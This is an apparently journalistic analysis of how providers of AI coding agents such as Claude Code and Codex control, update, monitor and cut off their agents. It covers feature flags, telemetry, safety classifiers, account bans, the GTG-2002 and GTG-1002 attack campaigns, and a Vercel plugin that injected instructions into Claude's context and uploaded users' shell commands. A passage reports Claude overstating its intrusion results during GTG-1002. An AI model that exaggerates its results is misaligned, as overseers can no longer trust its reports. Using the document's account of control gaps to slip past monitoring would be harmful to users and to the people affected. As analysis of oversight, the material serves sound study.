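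In April, Claude Code still prompted the user before applying a settings change that it classed as dangerous. The Register pointed out that Anthropic's code defined "dangerous", so Anthropic could revise the definition. On 31 October, Anthropic removed the approval prompt for settings that Team and Enterprise users receive from its server, so they no longer get a chance to object to those settings. The same release made Claude Code reject a stored copy of the settings that fails verification, which makes it harder to tamper with the settings on the machine.

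Some of the code is for features that Anthropic had not released. One experimental feature, limited to employees by a flag, downloads skills from a server and runs them. The Register argues that this feature would be a "theoretical remote code execution pathway" if Anthropic opened it to other accounts. The source code does not show that Anthropic has used the feature on customers' machines.

Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* describes KAIROS, a mode that runs in the background and checks every few seconds whether there is anything worth doing. It could fix errors or answer messages without a new instruction from the user. If the installed program contained this mode, a flag could turn a tool that waits for requests into one that starts work by itself. The source code alone doesn't show whether it did, because a developer can leave unfinished code out of a release.

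Anthropic can already put any code it likes into an update, so remote flags don't give it an entirely new power, but a provider can set them for some accounts and not others. Everyone who downloads a given version for the same type of machine should get the same file, which researchers can compare and study. Two people with identical files can still have different flags, so a researcher who tests her own copy learns how Claude Code behaves for her account that day, which may not be how it behaves for a customer in another country.

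Remote switches are also useful for safety, as when xAI used one to stop Grok Build's repository uploads.

### How a privacy setting can close a control channel

Claude Code's telemetry setting also controls feature flags, for practical reasons. A flag service often needs details about an installation, such as its version or account, to determine which value to return. A provider testing two versions of a feature also needs usage data to compare them. The Register reports that Anthropic first used Statsig for this and then moved to GrowthBook, a platform for analytics and such comparisons. OpenAI had bought Statsig in September 2025, which The Register presumes prompted the move.

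A user who opts out of analytics may therefore lose a safety control without intending to. Suppose Anthropic discovers that a new feature sometimes deletes the wrong files and turns it off with a flag. An installation that doesn't fetch flags uses the default built into the program. If that default is "on", the feature keeps running until the user installs a new version. If it is "off", the user never had the feature and was safer without flags.

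Many of the machines that don't fetch flags probably belong to companies. In its November release notes, Anthropic lists Amazon Bedrock, Google's cloud, Microsoft Foundry and gateways, alongside the `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` setting, as cases in which Claude Code works without fetching flags. Companies often choose these routes for tighter control of their data, but an emergency change made through a flag may then not reach their machines.

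The minimum version requirement could have the same weakness. If Claude Code gets the minimum version number only through the flag service, an installation that never contacts the service may not receive the new number when Anthropic raises it. The Register does not report testing this.

Someone who chose Claude Code's strictest privacy level, which also stops automatic updates, could miss both the flag and the corrected program.

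A provider can reduce this problem by choosing safe defaults, as Anthropic did in November when it made auto mode act more cautiously without the server's check. A provider could also publish emergency settings in a small file that every harness downloads without sending an account identifier or usage data. The provider would still see each machine's network address, but users wouldn't have to accept analytics to receive a safety fix.

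### A fix for a mixed fleet

Publishing an update may not correct a dangerous behaviour on every machine. In an invented example, a company has 100 developer machines. On a Monday, Anthropic learns that Claude Code wrongly classifies a certain delete command as a harmless read and runs it without asking. Anthropic immediately releases a corrected version. It also has a flag that makes Claude Code ask before running that command.

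| Machines | Installation | When the new version arrives | Does the flag reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Native, `latest` channel | At the next start after the download | Yes |
| 10 | Native, `latest` channel, telemetry off | At the next start after the download | No |
| 20 | Native, `stable` channel | After about a week | Yes |
| 15 | Pinned to one version with `DISABLE_UPDATES` | When the company distributes it | Yes |
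| 10 | Closed network, with Claude in a private cloud | When the company brings it in | No |
| 5 | A fork, meaning a separately maintained program based on Claude Code | Only if its maintainers copy the fix | No |

If every developer on the `latest` channel restarts Claude Code by Tuesday, the new version protects 50 machines. The flag protects 75, including 35 that don't have the new version yet, so together they cover 85. If Anthropic hadn't already put the relevant code behind a flag, only 50 would be protected, and even the 20 on the stable channel would normally wait about a week for the new version.

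Pinning the program on the 15 machines doesn't freeze its behaviour, because they still fetch flags and their model can change. To keep the agent as steady as possible, the company would also have to turn off flags and request a specific model by its full name. But turning off flags would cut the machines off from the emergency switch, and they would keep the faulty command check until the company distributed a new version.

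Anthropic could instead raise the minimum version. Claude Code would then fail to start on the pinned machines at the next launch, assuming they receive the new minimum. The dangerous behaviour would stop, but the developers couldn't use Claude Code until the company installed a newer version, because `DISABLE_UPDATES` prevents them from updating it themselves. Sessions already running might continue, since The Register describes the check as running at launch.

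A change to the model on Anthropic's servers could reach 90 machines, including the five forks if they use Anthropic's API. Anthropic could, for instance, train the model to avoid the command. This would reduce the risk, but the model might still produce the command in an unusual situation, and the harness's faulty check would still let it run.

The ten machines on the closed network depend on the customer for updates. The Register's researcher concluded that a government agency could keep Claude Code out of Anthropic's reach by using a public-sector cloud, blocking the data-gathering and update addresses, and pinning the version, among other steps. The US government had argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter its technology during military operations. In a declaration on 20 March 2026, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied that only the government and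 its cloud provider could access the running system, and that Anthropic supplied updates only when the customer requested or approved them. If he is right, Anthropic can neither secretly interfere with such a system nor repair it without the customer's help.

Codex allows an even more isolated installation, because it can run with a model on the user's own computer. If that computer has no network connection, OpenAI cannot change the harness or the model.

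Forks can outlast the provider's attempts to withdraw the code. After Anthropic published Claude Code's source by mistake in March, it sent takedown requests for thousands of copies. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reports that people had forked Claw Code, a recreated version, almost 100,000 times. Engineer's Codex found that Anthropic had removed direct copies through copyright claims while the rewritten version was still online. A GitHub fork is only a copy of a repository, so the number of people who run the program may be far lower. Those people depend on someone other than Anthropic to fix it. Codex CLI's licence allows forks, and OpenAI couldn't force people who use them to adopt its updates.

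Even on the 85 machines that receive a fix by Tuesday, the fix prevents only future mistakes. It doesn't restore files that the agent deleted on Sunday, and it may not stop a script that the agent wrote and the user scheduled to run every night. A provider can quickly correct many machines that install its updates or fetch its flags, but it can't correct every copy of the agent.

### Faulty releases

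A provider can distribute a mistake as quickly as a fix. Claude Code users complained for much of March and April 2026 that the agent had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed the problem and traced it to three changes.

| Change | Introduced | Undone or fixed | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reasons less by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
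| Claude Code clears old reasoning from idle sessions, but a bug makes it do so repeatedly | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| An instruction tells Claude to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

The first was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort performed slightly worse but was much faster on most tasks. Users disagreed with the trade-off. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog and later added notices about how to reverse it, but most people kept the new default. A change may therefore affect most users even when they can see and refuse it.

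The second change was supposed to save time and money. When a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every turn after that. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

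This bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and normally no more than 100 in its final answer. Anthropic had tested this for several weeks without finding a problem, but one test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

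The changes affected different groups at different times, which made the pattern hard to recognise. Anthropic's API wasn't affected, so developers who called Claude from an independent harness avoided these faults. A copy of Claude Code pinned to a February version would presumably have avoided the bug introduced on 26 March, but the company's fully updated machines would have received it.

The stable channel's one-week delay could have spared users most or all of the four-day change in April. But the March bug was in use for 15 days, so it had probably reached the stable channel before Anthropic knew to skip those releases. The delay could then have made stable users wait longer for the fix.

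Fortune (2026) reports that some subscribers cancelled and that a senior AI executive at AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Security professionals also warned about the quality of the code it produced. Anthropic's account describes poorer work rather than destroyed data, so the episode is evidence of how far a fault can spread and how long it can last. A fault in a permission check could spread in the same way.

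The update process itself creates risks. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed the accidental publication of its source code in March on a missed manual step. He favoured more automation, with Claude checking the results. Hindustan Times' *Claude Code leak explained* reports that a separate attack on axios, a widely used npm package, increased the risk for people who installed updates on the same day, 31 March. Those users would have been safer delaying the update. Anthropic recommended its native installer instead of npm.

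An update can also change what an existing setting does. Before version 0.134.0, Codex users could keep named profiles in the main configuration file. Newer versions read each profile only from its own file. A developer who had stored stricter sandbox limits in an old profile would need to move them for the new version to apply them. OpenAI documents the change, but an automatic update could arrive before she reads about it.

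After the April problems, Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly and to have more of its staff use the public version. For changes that might make Claude less capable, it also promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts, in which only some users get a change at first. A gradual rollout limits how many people a bad release can affect, but it would delay an urgent safety fix for everyone outside the first group. The provider would have to decide for each fix whether the known danger it addresses outweighs the risk of a new mistake.

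## Detecting misuse and cutting off access

A provider can't update every copy of its agent, but every copy needs a model to work. If the provider refuses to generate the next tool call, the harness has nothing to run. The provider can cut off a pinned version, a fork or a machine with telemetry off this way, as long as the requests go to that provider's servers.

### Ways to withhold a tool call

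Providers train their models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as one to steal passwords. They also run safety classifiers, which Anthropic describes as smaller AI systems that detect requests for prohibited help and harmful outputs from the main model. These classifiers protect other people from the user, unlike the approval reviewers described earlier, which mainly protect users from their own agent.

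| Response | What reaches the user's machine | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | A message without a tool call | Ask for something else |
| A classifier blocks the request | An error or a stop signal | Edit the message or start a new session |
| The server reroutes the request | An answer from a less capable model | Continue with weaker help |
| The provider suspends the account | No more model output | Nothing through that account |

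Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 5 and 5.5 check every request, including files, memory and web results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. In a coding session, a file in the project can therefore trigger a classifier even if the user typed nothing suspicious. If the request looks like higher-risk offensive security work, such as writing an exploit, the server may pass it to the older Opus 4.8. The server blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning without passing them to another model.

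Claude Code tells the user about the switch and stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

Developers who call Claude through the API have to set up this fallback themselves. If they don't, Anthropic responds to a blocked request with status code 200, which normally means success, and the stop reason "refusal". An independent harness that doesn't check the stop reason could treat the block as a finished turn.

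OpenAI introduced similar rerouting for Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having high cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, as of June 2026, classifiers sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of Codex CLI showed a notice, so other users could get weaker answers without knowing why. The checks also applied to whole accounts, but OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. By November, according to OpenAI, its systems could block, slow or reroute a request.

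It is unconfirmed whether Google, beyond the logging already described, blocks or reroutes flagged requests from Gemini CLI.

Rerouting a user's requests to a weaker model limits the help the user gets, but the agent keeps its access to the machine. The weaker model can still issue commands, and the harness runs them under the same permissions as before.

### When lawful work looks like an attack

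Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. A tester and a criminal may run the same commands, and the main difference is whether the system's owner gave permission. A user can claim to have it, but the provider can't confirm that from the conversation.

Classifiers therefore block some legitimate work. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes an unexpected block in Claude Code. The error message included a link to a form for requesting an exemption and a suggestion to switch to an older model if the refusals continued. Anthropic approved Helton for some security work a few days later.

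PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that security researchers' simple follow-up messages were being rejected because of something earlier in the conversation. The researchers had to start a new session. A passage that triggers a classifier once can trigger it again when it is re-sent on the next turn.

Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cybersecurity classifiers flag harmless requests more often than its classifiers in some other categories. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude produces any output, but only in biology, distillation and the development of frontier language models, where it says its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026.

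### Identity checks for security work

Both Anthropic and OpenAI relax some safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
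| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. In every tier, it forbids activities such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and it warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work.

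These checks help Anthropic establish who is asking, but they don't prove that a particular target agreed to a test. An in-house red team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and Anthropic still depends on the team to confirm this truthfully.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI, individuals can normally apply only for Blue, which covers defensive work such as malware analysis. Newer models have tighter rules, so GPT-6.2 Astra's standard safeguards still apply under Blue, and OpenAI relaxes them only for approved Red organisations. Approval takes effect only when the user turns Daybreak on for the request.

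Individual Daybreak users also need a physical security key for their OpenAI account, and they can lose their approval if they remove the key. This makes it harder for a thief to use an approved account. Verification can still fail. OpenAI removed access from some Blue users and asked them to apply again after it found a technical fault in its verification process.

Users may also have to accept more monitoring in exchange for fewer blocks. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme, except for some organisations' internal work. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI warned that it might limit its more permissive cyber models where it has little visibility, such as under zero data retention. OpenAI now requires customers who use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention to set up Private Safety Processing.

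### The 2025 extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation, which Anthropic calls GTG-2002, may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped write the ransom notes, which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

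Anthropic had unusually direct evidence of the criminal's intentions because Claude Code sent it the criminal's CLAUDE.md file along with the requests. The file included attack methods and priorities for choosing targets. Anthropic also describes Claude analysing stolen financial records to set ransom amounts, so the requests contained some of the victims' data.

The traffic is weaker evidence of what happened to the victims. Anthropic writes that the operation "potentially" affected the 17 organisations and doesn't report how many paid. Anthropic had the text that passed through Claude, while the victims could check their systems and bank accounts.

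Anthropic doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the operation. After discovering it, Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical indicators with partners, and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity. Indicators are traces, such as network addresses or malware file names, that other defenders can search for in their own records.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic detected a second campaign in mid-September 2025 and described it in November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to Anthropic, a group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

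The group concealed its purpose from Claude, and individual tasks looked legitimate. Some of the work continued across sessions over several days. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went unnoticed.

After the first detection, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. The group could therefore have kept using accounts that Anthropic hadn't yet found. Anthropic also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

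Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It bases this estimate on the timing and volume of requests. At the peak, Claude Code sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person to have typed each one.

That rate is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't establish the 80 to 90% figure. Ordinary coding agents also send many requests after a single prompt, and several subagents can work at once. Anthropic would need the content of the requests to distinguish an automated attack from an automated test suite. It has not published the calculation behind its estimate.

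Anthropic also takes the fact that Claude received much more data than it wrote as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information. But coding sessions normally have the same imbalance, as in the token refresh example, so it supports Anthropic's conclusion only together with evidence that the data came from a victim.

Claude's messages were not reliable evidence of success either. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings, claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret. Counting every break-in Claude claimed would therefore have overestimated the damage. Anthropic doesn't explain how it confirmed the successful ones, but a victim's login records could show whether a stolen password had worked.

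### What outsiders could check

The security blog mbgsec (2025) criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators, code or network recordings from GTG-1002. Without them, other companies couldn't search their own systems for the same attackers, and researchers couldn't repeat the analysis. Anthropic had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but the public had to rely on its summary.

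mbgsec also questioned why Chinese spies would use a closely monitored American product when China has capable models of its own. That is a reasonable doubt about the attribution, but it isn't evidence that the attack didn't happen. The group may have preferred Claude Code because it worked better, or accepted the risk of discovery.

Anthropic says with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign, but has not published the evidence. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, says more cautiously that the group has a "likely China nexus".

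In a summary published with the full report, Anthropic claimed that the attackers made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The original figure was hundreds of times too high, and readers without access to the traffic could not have corrected it.

Anthropic has since published more details that outsiders can check. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes malware names and attackers' network addresses for some cases. In one case, Russian-speaking spies used Claude Code and redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to deliver malware. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026, which supports Anthropic's account of the technique, though not necessarily its claims about how much of the work Claude did.

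### Patterns across banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had misused Claude Code. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and had enough information about, so Claude Code's true share of misuse could be different.

They gave each account a risk score based on the threat the user appeared to pose, Claude's contribution and the possible harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

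GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but it used only 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. A detector that counted suspicious techniques would not have singled it out. The group stood out because it had Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence, so a provider has to link requests to detect this kind of operation. Anthropic is developing signals for such sequences.

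These statistics can't include misuse that never reaches the providers' servers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or another company's service to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

### Several accounts and stolen keys

An attacker can split work across several accounts so that each shows only part of the evidence, but the provider can still look for similarities between the accounts. In a case of suspected distillation by DeepSeek, Anthropic found more than 150,000 exchanges and linked accounts through their timing, identical patterns of use and shared payment methods. Such similarities can be misleading, because employees of one company may share a payment card and run the same automated jobs every morning.

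Stolen API keys are a harder problem because the requests come under a real customer's name. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political groups entirely on stolen keys. In these cases, the thieves had taken the keys from customers, not from Anthropic's systems.

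Disabling a stolen key stops the thief but may also interrupt the customer's business, while waiting to investigate lets the thief continue. Keys that expire quickly reduce this problem, and Anthropic requires organisations in its verification programme to replace their keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access.

### When a block comes too late

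In principle, the provider could stop any command before it reaches the user's machine. Anthropic can also block an answer after Claude has started writing it. But a command may look harmless until its result comes back, and by then it has already run.

Suppose a thief uses an agent to copy patient records from a clinic. How much a block prevents depends on when the provider recognises the theft:

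| When the provider blocks the session | What it can prevent | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's first command | All of the agent's help with the theft | Any access the thief already had |
| While the model is writing the copy command | The agent's copying of the records | The agent's search of the clinic's network |
| After a tool result contains patients' names | Further copying that needs the model | The thief's possession of those names |
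| After a copying program starts in the background | New commands from the model | The program, which keeps running |
| Ten days after the theft | The thief's next session on that account | The theft, and any hidden access left behind |

In the fourth case, the copying would finish even if the provider banned the account within seconds. The ban stops model output, but the operating system doesn't end a running process when the harness loses access to its model. Someone with access to the thief's machine or the clinic's network would have to stop the program.

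Banning GTG-1002 from Claude would also not remove the access it had gained to victims' systems. In one intrusion, Claude created a hidden user account that would let the attackers return, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams. The victims therefore needed a warning so they could check their own systems.

Attacks can also move faster than an investigation. In one 2026 case, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. By comparison, the investigation into GTG-1002 took ten days. Automatic blocking can be fast enough, but only if the classifier detects the danger from what it has received so far.

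A mistaken block can also cause harm. If an agent is halfway through moving a shop's orders to a new database, a block could leave some orders in the old database and some in the new one. The developer can finish by hand or with another model, but she first has to work out which steps the agent completed.

A ban from one provider likewise doesn't stop an attacker who has another model ready. The security researcher Tim Becker argued in PiunikaWeb's April report that serious attackers use models on their own servers anyway, though the campaigns that Anthropic found show that this isn't always true.

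### Claude subscriptions in other harnesses

In January 2026, Anthropic blocked independent harnesses that presented themselves as Claude Code to use Claude subscriptions. VentureBeat quotes Shihipar as saying the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". The change caused Anthropic's abuse filters to ban some users by mistake. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Anthropic had lifted all the known bans by 10 January.

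According to PiunikaWeb's summary, Shihipar explained the policy by saying that these harnesses broke Anthropic's terms and produced unusual traffic without telemetry, which made it harder to debug problems, manage rate limits and support users. He named the API as the supported way to connect other software to Claude.

The explanation is plausible for technical support. If a bug makes an independent harness send the same request repeatedly, Anthropic may have only the requests and no error report. But Claude Code users can turn telemetry off and keep their subscriptions, so missing telemetry can't be the whole reason for the restriction. Anthropic can also scan for misuse without telemetry, because the prompts and tool results still reach its servers. Anthropic may lose the session labels that help it link requests, but PiunikaWeb's summary doesn't mention this.

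Cost was another reason. In April, Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quoted Boris Cherny saying that Anthropic's subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." API customers pay for what they use, but a subscription has a fixed price, so a subscriber who runs an agent for hours can cost Anthropic far more than an ordinary user without paying more.

The restriction pushed some users toward a competitor. OpenCode, an independent harness, quickly released a version that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions, and some Claude users cancelled their plans.

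In May, Anthropic again allowed outside harnesses on paid plans, but with a separate monthly credit for their use, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). The credit limits Anthropic's costs but doesn't provide the missing telemetry, which suggests that cost mattered more to Anthropic than telemetry.

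## What employers, cloud hosts and plugin makers see

Several parties besides the provider can follow a coding agent's work. A developer's employer can copy the harness's records to its own server. A cloud company may run the model in the provider's place, and a plugin's maker can run code on the developer's machine. Some of these parties receive information that the provider doesn't.

### Managed settings

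An employer controls Claude Code mainly through managed settings, which come from a file on each machine or from Anthropic's server. Soldani calls these the only layer of control that a user can't unset. An employer can use them to forbid commands, require a sandbox or permit only its own hooks.

Employers can also use managed settings to send the harness's records to their own collector through OpenTelemetry, the export described earlier. Before version 2.1.217, a developer could divert some of these records by setting a more specific address for them. Anthropic says Claude Code now removes such addresses at startup. A developer can still switch off a whole category of records, unless the employer has fixed that setting too.

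A settings file on the laptop should apply no matter which account the developer uses, so the bank in the earlier example might have its own record of a session its developer ran under a personal account.

### What the employer's collector receives

These are the main events that Claude Code can export. The last column lists content that stays out unless the employer turns it on.

| Event | Recorded by default | Optional content |
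|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | Time and length of the prompt | Its text |
| `assistant_response` | Length of the model's reply | Its text |
| `tool_decision` | The tool, whether the call was accepted, and what kind of decision it was | The command |
| `tool_result` | Success, duration, and size of the input and output | The command, other inputs and error messages |
| `api_request` | Model, tokens and estimated cost | None (full requests are a separate event) |
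| `api_refusal` | That a request ended in a refusal | The category, such as `cyber` |
| `permission_mode_changed` | The old and new modes | None |
| `plugin_loaded` | Each enabled plugin, and whether it has hooks | Names of third-party plugins |

By default, an employer can see that a shell command ran for three seconds and succeeded, but not which command it was. Setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` lets the employer see the commands too.

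The most revealing option, `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`, copies entire model requests and responses, so the employer gets nearly everything the model provider receives. Claude Code always removes the model's extended thinking from these copies and by default cuts each one off at 60 KB, but the employer can have it write untruncated copies to files.

An update can widen what an employer collects. When Anthropic added the event for model replies, employers that already logged prompts also began receiving the text of replies, unless they had turned that event off. A developer who had agreed to prompt logging might not know about the change.

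Codex exports metrics on token use, response times, model requests, tool calls and approvals, according to AWS's *Set up OpenTelemetry for OpenAI Codex*. Codex's event records leave out prompt text by default but include a snippet of each tool's output. An employer using the defaults may therefore see more tool output from Codex than from Claude Code.

The records and the prompts can also go to different companies. In one setup AWS describes, Codex sends its metrics to Amazon's monitoring service, CloudWatch, and its model requests to whichever provider the customer chooses.

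### Tracing one prompt

Consider again the developer whose agent deleted invoices on 1 September. Suppose her employer had turned on prompt text and tool details, and its collector still has the records when the auditor calls 45 days later. The company could trace the deletion like this:

1. It searches that day's `tool_result` events for shell commands and finds `python tidy_storage.py`.
2. It copies the event's `prompt.id`, an identifier that Claude Code attaches to everything that happens between one user prompt and the next.
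3. It filters all events by that identifier. This returns her prompt, the model requests, the decisions to write and run the script, and the results.
4. It checks the source of the decision to run the script. `user_temporary` normally means that she clicked "Yes", while `config` usually means that Claude Code didn't ask her.

The last step can be inconclusive because `config` covers standing rules, the permission mode and approvals from earlier in the session, and the event doesn't specify which of them applied.

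The company might also be missing the most important line of the script, which set the cut-off date. Claude Code shortens any tool input longer than 512 characters in these events, so the record of Claude writing the file may contain only the beginning of the script. Copies of the full requests would include the script. If Claude had committed it to git, the event would identify the commit, and the company could retrieve the file from the repository.

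If a hook rewrites a command during the permission check, these records can expose the change, because the `tool_decision` and `tool_result` events may contain different versions. The provider has only the version its model wrote, unless later text reveals the rewrite.

None of this gives the employer a list of deleted invoices, which would have to come from the storage service's logs. But the employer can add records from programs it wrote itself. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes a trace identifier to shell commands. If the employer's own deletion tool logs that identifier with each item it deletes, the employer can connect each deletion to the original prompt.

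The employer also needs to know whose session it was. When developers sign in with a Claude account, each event includes their email address. When they use an API key or a cloud host such as Amazon Bedrock, the only identifiers are a random installation ID and a session ID, so the employer has to add names itself. If they sign in through Anthropic's gateway for organisations, Claude Code adds their company identity automatically.

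### Cloud hosts

When a company uses Claude through **Amazon Bedrock**, Amazon receives the prompts. Meshintelligence writes in *Who Reads Your Prompts* that the cloud company runs its own copy of the model and Anthropic doesn't see what customers send. That is a blogger's account, but it is consistent with Anthropic's rule that Amazon keeps any data required for Covered Models on Bedrock.

Bedrock retains nothing by default. InfoQ (2026) describes an exception in June, when Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived with a mode called `provider_data_share`. According to Anthropic's later documentation, Amazon keeps the data, although the mode's name suggests that Amazon shared it with Anthropic. Some teams turned the mode on for a whole AWS account. The models were available for only three days, but those accounts didn't automatically return to zero retention. InfoQ recommended an organisation-wide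 policy that forbids every mode except `none`, with exceptions for approved accounts.

On **Google Cloud**, Google receives the prompts and keeps the data that must be retained for Covered Models, as Amazon does on Bedrock. Unlike Bedrock customers, Google Cloud customers reportedly need the contract amendment mentioned earlier to get zero retention.

For **Microsoft Foundry**, Anthropic explains in its documentation for the Claude desktop app that conversations go to the customer's Foundry address, and that their handling after that depends on the customer's hosting option. meshintelligence groups Foundry with Bedrock and Google Cloud, but its example is OpenAI's GPT running on Microsoft's servers rather than Claude. A company using Claude through Foundry would need to check its hosting option before assuming that Anthropic receives nothing.

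By default, Claude Code in the terminal sends Anthropic no metrics or error reports on any of these hosts, though survey ratings and hostname checks continue.

The Claude desktop app, by contrast, sends Anthropic crash reports and product analytics even with one of these hosts, unless the employer turns them off. It also checks for updates and downloads a list of models. Two developers at the same company can therefore send their prompts to the same host while only the one using the desktop app sends analytics to Anthropic.

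Codex can use models on Bedrock too. Amazon then receives the prompts, while OpenAI may still receive Codex's usage metrics.

### Gateways

Companies place gateways between the harness and the model to manage costs, keep logs or switch between models. Whoever runs the gateway can normally read the prompts and tool results that pass through it, as can the company that runs the model.

The gateway may belong to the company that makes the harness. Chaser Systems' *What data do coding agents send and where to* captured the traffic of Junie, a coding agent from JetBrains. Junie sent all prompts through JetBrains' server instead of directly to Anthropic. The tester had selected Claude Sonnet 4, but Junie first used gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to summarise the task. If a user chooses Claude in such a product, another company's model may therefore process her text as well.

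### Vercel's plugin

A plugin can send data to yet another company. Vercel, which hosts websites, makes a plugin that gives coding agents guidance on its products. When Vercel launched the plugin, it explained that the plugin observes file edits and terminal commands to decide which guidance to add.

In April 2026, the developer Akshay Chugh was using Claude Code on a project unrelated to Vercel when a question appeared about sharing prompts with the company. TechRadar's *'That felt wrong'* reports that Chugh then read the Vercel plugin's source code. The plugin had inserted instructions into Claude's context to ask the question and run a shell command depending on the answer. Nothing on the screen showed that the question came from a plugin.

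The question described the data that Vercel was already collecting as anonymous and gave "skill injection patterns and tools used" as examples. But the plugin was sending Vercel the full text of shell commands, whatever the user answered. It did this in every project, even though it contained code that could recognise Vercel projects.

A full command can be very revealing. For example, `psql postgres://admin:rosebud@db.rossi.example/orders` contains a database password and what may be a client's name.

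Vercel had not replied to TechRadar by publication, but andrewqu, an engineer who had worked on the plugin, answered critics on Hacker News. He confirmed that Vercel collected tool calls and shell commands, and said that it collected prompt text only from users who agreed. He called the data anonymous because Vercel attached it to a random identifier. But a random identifier doesn't make the command above anonymous, and it links that command to others from the same installation.

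andrewqu gave two reasons for the design. The plugin ran in every project so that it could help people start new ones, and Claude Code's plugin system offered no better way to ask for consent. The second reason may explain the odd question, but not why Vercel collected commands without asking.

Vercel has since reduced what the plugin collects. According to its documentation of 29 July, the plugin doesn't collect prompt text, shell commands or tool calls. By default, it still sends a daily signal that it is in use and the name of each Vercel skill the agent loads. Setting `VERCEL_PLUGIN_TELEMETRY=off` stops both. The documentation doesn't mention what happened to the commands Vercel had already collected.

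By June, Anthropic's *Vercel* listing showed 227,688 installs. The number of people affected is unknown because some users may have installed the plugin after the change or turned telemetry off.

Anthropic already had the commands because its model wrote them, and it would also have received the inserted consent question when it ran the model. But the plugin's uploads to Vercel were not part of the model traffic. An employer could have learned from `plugin_loaded` events that a plugin with hooks was active, but would have needed to read the plugin's code or monitor the network to discover the uploads.

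Plugins can also change what an agent does. Soldani warns that they can add programs to the shell's search path and replace the main session's system prompt.

### Who could reconstruct an incident, and who could stop it

The table describes a local Claude Code session. The harness author's row covers sessions where another company runs the model, because otherwise Anthropic fills both of the first two roles.

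| Party | Prompts | Command text | Output | Side effects | Account identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Yes | Yes | What the harness sends back | Only if a later request reveals them | Yes |
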